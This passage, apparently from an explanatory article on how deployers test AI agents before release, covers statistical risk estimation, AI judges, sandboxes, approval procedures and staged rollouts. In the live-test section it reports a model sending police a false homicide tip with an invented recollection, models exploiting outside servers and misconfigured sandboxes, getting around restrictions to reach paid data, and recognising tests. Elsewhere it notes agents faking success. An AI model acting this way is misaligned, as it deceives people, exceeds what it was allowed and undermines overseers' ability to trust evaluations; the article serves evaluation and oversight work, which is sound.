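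However, the safety score is itself an average, and its severity weights are too close together to represent large losses. The highest weight is only four times the lowest, but a $5,000 refund is 2,500 times as expensive as a $2 mistake. Agent B's wrong refunds, on 0.2% of requests, would count as serious, so its safety score would be 0.998. An agent that breaks a minor rule on 1% of requests would score slightly worse, at 0.9975. If each minor violation costs $2, that agent loses an average of 2 cents per request from violations, while B loses $10 from wrong refunds.

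Rabanser and colleagues also report the number of violations at each level of severity. Those counts are more useful to a deployer than the score, because the deployer can multiply each count by what a violation at that level would cost it.

### Searching for failures

If severe failures are very rare, testers may see none even after planting hazards. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. Testers would have to drive it at least 100 million miles to show that it meets this standard.

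Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a faster way to find failures in simulations. One of their agents controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing. The finished agent fell so rarely that random testing typically took 110,000 attempts to find one fall. Earlier versions had fallen much more often during training, so the researchers used those falls to train a program to predict which starting positions were likely to lead to a fall. They then generated many random positions and tested the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until it fell, which typically took 33 attempts. For a simulated racing car, the search took five attempts instead of about 1,000.

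The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its predecessors. A shop could do the same by testing a new refund agent first on the kinds of request the old one got wrong, but these tests might miss mistakes that only the new agent makes.

A search for failures doesn't show how often they occur. One fall in 33 attempts is a rate of 3%, more than 3,000 times the true rate. The search finds failures quickly because it chooses dangerous positions much more often than they occur by chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A search is most useful for finding problems to fix. To estimate a rate, testers have to know how much more often they chose each situation than it would normally arise.

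### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes this correction by giving each test run a weight:

weight = probability of the task in deployment ÷ probability of the task in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed runs ÷ number of runs

Suppose 1% of the shop's refund requests come from customers who share a name with another customer. Agent B refunds the wrong person on 20% of these requests and never on others, so it makes this mistake on 0.2% of all requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain, on average, only ten from customers with shared names. Agent B would refund the wrong person on an average of two, and there is about a 14% chance that the sample would show no wrong refunds.

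The shop could instead test 500 requests with shared names and 500 without. Shared names make up 50% of the test but 1% of real requests, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.02 (1% ÷ 50%). Each of the others has a weight of 1.98 (99% ÷ 50%). If the agent makes 100 wrong refunds, all on requests with shared names, the estimate is

100 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2%

Without the weights, the shop would have calculated 10%. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for 1,000 random requests. The shop would need more than 50,000 random requests to be as precise.

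This precision depends on the shop being right that shared names cause the problem. One additional wrong refund among the 500 other requests would have a weight of 1.98 and double the estimate to 0.4%. Even if none of the 500 led to a wrong refund, the rate on such requests could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure a known danger, but not the number needed to rule out an unknown one.

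#### Rare answers from a language model

Testers can also repeat the same request many times, because a model may respond safely thousands of times before giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

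Angell and colleagues estimate such rates with fewer answers by sampling from an unsafe copy of the model, which they make by adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs. They weight each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. If the copy was 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

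Wording can also change the estimates greatly. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. The lowest estimates are hard to check, since even 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to confirm a rate of one in 8 million.

Most deployers can't use this method on an agent yet. It requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their main models. Angell and colleagues also tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length first. They propose extending the method to conversations by multiplying the ratios for each turn. Over a run with many turns, small differences between the two models could multiply into large differences in how much each run counts, so a few runs might determine the whole estimate.

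### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach uses the worst results in a small test to forecast the worst results in a much larger deployment. Jones and colleagues first estimate the probability that each test request leads to a failure. Some requests are more likely to cause a failure than others, even if none does so most of the time. The researchers then use the pattern in the ten highest probabilities to predict how high the probabilities would get among a larger number of requests.

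The pattern they found is that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, the forecasts are:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst request |
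|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tested, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test requests instead of the worst ten.

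A factor of ten can change a deployer's decision. If wrong refunds cost an average of $1 per request, agent B is still worth using, but at $10 it isn't. The forecasts also depend heavily on just ten requests and rest on the assumption that future requests will resemble those in the test.

The method can also take more runs than it saves. In an experiment on complete answers, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers per request to estimate each probability. Doing the same for 1,000 refund requests would take at least 100,000 runs, while 15,000 clean runs would be enough to put an upper bound of $1 on B's average loss from wrong refunds. Testers could reduce the number of runs by stopping early on requests that look safe.

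### Errors by AI judges

Most of these methods need a way to decide whether a run did harm. People can't read thousands of long runs, so testers often use AI judges, which make mistakes. Rahman and colleagues tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in runs that people had already marked. The best result was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks. Even when the models only had to judge whether a run had failed, some raised too many false alarms and others missed too many real failures.

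False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge flags 90% of wrong refunds but also 1% of harmless runs. Agent B makes 20 wrong refunds in 10,000 requests. The judge would flag 18 of them, along with about 100 harmless runs. If the shop counted every flag as a wrong refund, it would estimate B's average loss from wrong refunds at about $59 per request instead of $10. It would also estimate a loss of $50 per request for agent A, which never issues wrong refunds.

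If the shop knew the judge's error rates, it could correct the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For agent B, this gives (1.18% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or about 0.2%. But a small error in the false alarm rate would ruin the correction. If the shop thought the rate was 1.2% instead of 1%, it would estimate a negative number of wrong refunds. The shop would do better to have an employee check all 118 flagged runs, which is far less work than reading 10,000.

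The shop can estimate what share of wrong refunds its judge misses by planting known ones in a set of runs and counting how many the judge flags. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the runs that their AI tool had flagged, which measures false alarms but not missed failures. An employee who read a few hundred of the shop's nearly 9,900 unflagged runs would probably find neither of the two wrong refunds that the judge missed.

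Lia and Roy Dipta use a program with fixed rules, rather than AI judges, for their main results. The program correctly classified all 21 test runs with known outcomes, and two AI judges agreed with at least 95% of its decisions. But 95% agreement is weak evidence that the program detects a failure that occurs on 0.2% of runs, because a judge that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect grader 99.8% of the time. Fixed rules can also find only the failures that somebody anticipated. Rahman and colleagues hadn't expected agents to fake success, and discovered it by examining mistakes that fitted none of their categories.

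### Live tests and sandboxes

The most realistic test gives an agent real tasks on live systems, where it can do harm. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on live websites during tests. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip.

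Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

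In other tests, models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. A live test therefore needs monitoring that can stop a harmful action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that does this. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

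A sandbox, an isolated copy of the systems an agent would use, prevents most of this harm but can have gaps. Anthropic reviewed its recent tests and found that models had taken advantage of misconfigured sandboxes but had not compromised any outside system as a result.

Sandboxes can also hide how an agent would behave in real use. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip, often recognized artificial tests. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on the model, which covers tests of extreme behavior such as attempting a murder or framing someone for financial crimes. The model showed clear signs of knowing that these scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations.

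Even if an agent behaves the same way in a sandbox as in deployment, a sandbox test can show only what the agent did, such as deleting a database. Testers still have to work out how much harm that would have caused in deployment.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests that security tests combine a stable set of tasks, which allows comparisons over time, with a changing set based on recent events. It also recommends monitoring the agent's tool use and file access from outside its environment, so that the agent can't tamper with the records.

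A shop could do something similar by replaying last month's refund requests in a copy of its database with payments switched off. It could compare the agent's refunds with those its employees made, and add requests with shared names or unclear errors. But the recorded customers can't respond to anything new the agent says, so the shop would still learn some things only from a staged release, in which the agent starts with a small share of real requests.

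## From test results to a deployment decision

A test gives the shop an estimate of an agent's value, a range of uncertainty and perhaps a count of severe failures. The shop must then decide whether those results are good enough. It should set the rules for that decision before the test, as it should its prices, by writing down exactly what it will deploy, which results would justify approval, and what it will do if the results are unclear.

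### What a refund cap does to agent B

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat the deployed system as the model together with its tools, permissions and human oversight, and argue that test results are evidence only for the exact configuration tested. They advise describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were untrusted software.

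Suppose the shop's payment system blocks any refund over $100 from agent B and passes the request to an employee. If B still issues wrong refunds on 0.2% of requests, and each costs the full $100, a run is worth

95% × $5 − 4.8% × $2 − 0.2% × $100 = $4.45

Without the cap, the same model loses $5.35 a run.

The $4.45 leaves out the cost of requests passed to staff. If a share h of requests exceeds the cap, and each costs $2 to hand over, a run is worth about $4.45 − h × $6.45. Agent B is better than the employee alone if h is below 69%, but better than agent A only if h is below about 2.4%. A shop selling phone cases might stay below 2.4%, but a furniture shop probably wouldn't.

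The cap also makes B much easier to test. It cuts the standard deviation of a run's value from $224 to about $5, so the shop needs about 90 runs instead of 190,000 to estimate B's expected value to within $1.

A cap on each refund does not limit how many refunds B pays. If a bad update made B pay $100 on every request, the shop would lose $100,000 in a day of 1,000 requests, so it should also limit the daily total. Neither limit would stop B from disclosing a customer's data.

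### Approving an agent on its lower bound

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a full approval procedure. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that sells AI data and evaluations. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Define the work: the kinds of case, the agent's tools, what counts as success and the target success rate. If some failures are much worse than others, also define a loss for each outcome and a limit on losses.
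2. Run the agent on a sample of cases. Record the results, the costs and anything that might show which results need review, such as the agent's stated confidence.
3. Use half the cases to choose the cheapest review policy that meets the target. The policy might be to review every result with a stated confidence below 80%.
4. Freeze the agent and the review policy, then apply them to the other half.
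5. Calculate a lower confidence bound for the success rate of the agent and reviewers together. Approve them only if this bound meets the target.

The success rate in the last step is

share accepted × agent's success rate on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

If the system fails, the deployer may change the policy, but must test the new version on new cases.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a way to choose and approve a policy with the same pilot data, using a statistical correction for the number of policies tried. If no policy passes, people handle all the tasks.

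#### Sixteen agents auditing patient records

Chatrath and colleagues tried their procedure on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They set a target of 76% and assumed that clinicians would correctly resolve 90% of the cases they reviewed. These are six of the 16 agents:

| Agent | Success rate alone | Cases reviewed | Estimated success with review | Lower 95% bound | Approved |
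|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

GLM-5.2's estimate met the target, but its lower bound did not. Its policy sent only 41 of the 375 held-out cases to clinicians, so the result depended mostly on the agent's work. The agent was right on about 74.5% of the accepted cases, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. Even if the clinicians had made no errors, the lower bound would have been only about 73.6%.

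GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but clinicians had to review a third more cases with GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Choosing the cheapest policy that just meets a target favours policies that scored well by luck on the first half of the cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore required policies to score 5 percentage points above the target on that half. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen policies then passed the held-out test, compared with 46% without the margin.

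The weakest part of the study is the clinicians' 90% success rate, which nobody measured. If it were 80%, nine of the 16 agents would have to send every case to a clinician to meet the target. Reviewers also tend to receive the harder cases, so a deployer should measure their success on the cases the policy sends them.

#### Adding a limit on losses

When some errors are much worse than others, Chatrath and colleagues suggest also requiring an upper confidence bound on CVaR, the average loss among the worst outcomes, to stay below a fixed limit. They did not apply such a limit in the clinical study. They warn that these estimates can rest on very few observations. For example, the worst 1% of 375 cases is fewer than four. They recommend reporting how many cases the estimate depends on. If the bound is too imprecise, they recommend answering "insufficient evidence" instead of relaxing the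 limit.

The warning is especially important because the bound comes from bootstrapping, which cannot produce a loss that never occurred in the test. Agent B has a 47% chance of completing 375 runs without a wrong refund. If that happened, its largest observed loss would be $2, and it would pass almost any CVaR limit.

The shop should therefore also use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the rate of wrong refunds. After 375 clean runs, that rate could still be as high as 0.8%, which would cost an average of $40 a run without the cap but only 80 cents with it. So the same test could justify using B with the cap but not without it.

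### Changing an agent that is already running

Deployers keep changing their agents after release. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much deployers can learn about a change from the logs of past runs before the change takes effect. In its main example, a second model gives each of a coding agent's commands a risk score. The current system runs every command, while the proposed one adds a gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try something else.

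The deployer applies the new rule to each logged run, up to the point where it would act differently from the old one. There are three possibilities:

- **The rules never differ.** The logged outcome stands.
- **The new rule would end the run.** The deployer counts the run as a failure and includes any harm that had already happened.
- **The new rule would refuse a command and let the agent continue.** The log contains no such refusal, so it can't show what the agent would do next. Without further evidence, the deployer has to allow for both the best and the worst possible outcome.

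Zhao and colleagues decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show that at most 25% of runs would be harmful and at least 37% would complete the task. They applied this rule to two gates, using 7,200 logged runs.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a refused command | 14% | 41% |
| Harmful runs, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harmful runs, after targeted reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
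| Harmful runs in a live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Decline | Approve |

For gate 2, the 10.0% includes only harm that happened before a refusal or in runs without one. The 45.1% is the figure if every run that continued after a refusal became harmful. Both gates' intervals include 25%, so the log alone was not enough to make either decision.

The researchers had saved copies of the test environment before risky commands, so they could restart the unsettled runs from those points with the gate in place. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live test and used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. This comparison excludes the calls used to produce the original log. With those included, that live test would have used about half as many calls as the log and reruns together.

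Treating each refusal as the end of the run would have been simpler, but it would have put gate 1's harm rate at 24.45%, just within the limit. A deployer who relied on that figure would have approved a gate that failed in the live test.

The shop would face the same problem with its refund cap. If every request over $100 goes straight to an employee, the shop can work out the cap's effect from last month's logs. But if B receives only a refusal and can continue, the shop can't tell from those logs whether B would split a $5,000 refund into 50 payments of $100.

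Logs also need enough detail. Zhao and colleagues used 300 logged runs to set an upper limit on the harm rate for a gate that ends runs. The limit was 6.4% if the log recorded when harm occurred. Without the timing, it rose to 15.9%, because some of the harm might have come before the gate acted.

The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule. When the researchers announced a gate in the agent's instructions, the gate ended 181 of 400 runs, compared with 153 when they didn't announce it. Logs may also be of little use when the model changes. A new model reproduced none of the 99 logged runs the researchers tried, so a deployer would have to run new tests on it.

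*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) considers agents that rewrite their own instructions or tools. Lonkar proposes comparing an updated agent's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version rather than the latest one, because small losses add up. If each update may reduce accuracy by one point, ten updates could reduce it by ten. Lonkar has not tested the proposal on a real agent.

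### Four possible decisions

A deployer does not have to choose between full release and none. *AgentAssay* (2026) includes a release check for agents with three results: deploy, block, or ask a person to decide if the tests are inconclusive. The shop could use four:

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| Even the top of the plausible range of value is below the baseline, or severe failures clearly exceed their limit | Reject the agent, or restrict its permissions and test it again |
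| The evidence is unclear, and more test runs would be worth their cost | Test further |
| The agent looks worth using, tests cannot reproduce some important conditions, and the shop can afford the worst plausible loss from a trial | Release it to a small share of requests |
| The bottom of the range is above the baseline, and severe failures are within their limit on real requests | Release it fully |

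If the decision is to "test further", the shop should fix the number of extra runs in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks, rather than add runs until the agent passes. If testers apply an ordinary 5% significance test after each of five equal batches, the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist rises to about 14%.

### What more testing is worth

More testing has value only if its result could change the decision. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, apply this principle to people such as patent examiners, who must decide when to stop searching for earlier inventions. They start with the value of perfect information:

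value of perfect information = average value of the best choices if the truth were known − expected value of the best choice now

No test can be worth more than this, so a deployer should stop testing if even perfect information would not repay its cost.

Suppose the shop's only options are agent B without a cap and the employee alone, and it expects 10,000 requests before it replaces B. It believes there is an 80% chance that B never issues wrong refunds and would earn $46,500, and a 20% chance that B issues them on 0.2% of requests and would lose $53,500. Using B now has an expected value of

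80% × $46,500 − 20% × $53,500 = $26,500

If the shop knew which case it faced, it would use B only in the good case, for an average of $37,200. Perfect information is therefore worth $10,700.

If B had the fault, a test of 1,000 runs would have an 86% chance of revealing at least one wrong refund. Using B only if the test revealed none would raise the shop's expected value to about $35,750, so the test is worth about $9,250. Another 1,000 runs would add about $1,250. If each run costs $2 to set up and check, 1,000 runs cost $2,000, so the shop should pay for the first 1,000 but not the second.

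The value of testing B also depends on the alternatives. If the shop could buy agent A, which would earn a reliable $43,000, the first 1,000 test runs of B would be worth only about $190. The shop should then buy A without testing B.

The weak point is the 80%, which is a guess. A shop that was 99% sure of B would value perfect information at only $535 and skip the test, even if its confidence was misplaced. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulations of a program that buys audits according to their expected value. The program's performance depended heavily on its starting beliefs, and with no initial feedback it could stop gathering information.

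### Releasing to a small share of requests

The shop can test B on live requests without risking money by running it in shadow mode, where B proposes refunds but only the employee can issue them. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer systems, recommends shadow mode before supervised actions and a limited release. It also recommends starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. But like a replay of old requests, shadow mode can't show how customers would respond to B.

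A small release can show this, but mistakes then cost real money. Suppose B handles a random 5% of the shop's 1,000 daily requests. It would take 20 days to handle 1,000. If the shop notices the first wrong refund immediately and withdraws B, its expected loss from wrong refunds is

20% × 86.5% × $5,000 = $865

This is less than the $2,000 cost of 1,000 test runs, and B saves labour in the meantime. With the $100 cap, the expected loss would be about $17. But if the shop finds wrong refunds only when it checks its accounts after 30 days, a faulty B will have issued three on average, at a cost of $15,000.

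*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends automatic triggers that withdraw an agent, for example after an unusual pattern of tool use. But as Lonkar points out, some actions are irreversible, so restoring the old version does not undo them. If customers bear the losses, the shop also needs to consider whether it is fair to run the trial on them.

Small releases are useful for updates too. If a faulty update caused wrong refunds on 1% of the requests it handled, a full release would cost the shop about $50,000 a day. Sending only 5% of requests to the new version would reduce that loss to about $2,500 a day.

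A pilot can still mislead. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that pilots often have more human oversight than the full release will, which can hide problems. If an employee checks all 50 of B's daily requests in the pilot but would check only a few of the 1,000 after full release, the pilot tests a different system. The results would also be too favourable if the shop gave B only easy requests.

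### Low-stakes uses

For many uses, such as suggesting newsletter titles, this much evaluation would cost more than any mistake. If the shop expected only 1,000 requests instead of 10,000, even perfect information about B would be worth only $1,070, less than the $2,000 cost of 1,000 test runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends matching release criteria to an agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work.

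Testing can also be much cheaper than running every agent on every task. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tried giving each agent a small test budget, dropping the worse half and repeating with the rest. On 48 software tasks, this method met their standard for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything, assuming the testers knew each task's cost in advance. The standard was lenient because it accepted any affordable agent that the full data could not distinguish from the best one, and with so few tasks, even a gap of 14.6 percentage points was not statistically clear.

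Testers can also stop once an estimate is precise enough. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) reports that this removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine experiments, with little effect on the scores. But precision that is adequate for a pass rate can be useless for estimating the rate of severe failures. The experiments stopped when the uncertainty range was less than 5 percentage points wide. A range of 0% to 5% for wrong refunds would allow an average loss of up to $250 a run. Pilditch's software is stricter when the measured rate is below 1%, but its default setting would still allow a range of nearly 0% to 1%, or an average loss of up to $50 a run.

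The stakes depend on the agent's permissions as well as its task. Buying eggs is a minor task, but an agent with an unrestricted payment card could spend far more than Operator did. Restricting permissions often takes less work than testing and doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent fails. A prepaid card would limit the loss on groceries, and a backup the agent couldn't access would have let PocketOS restore its database.
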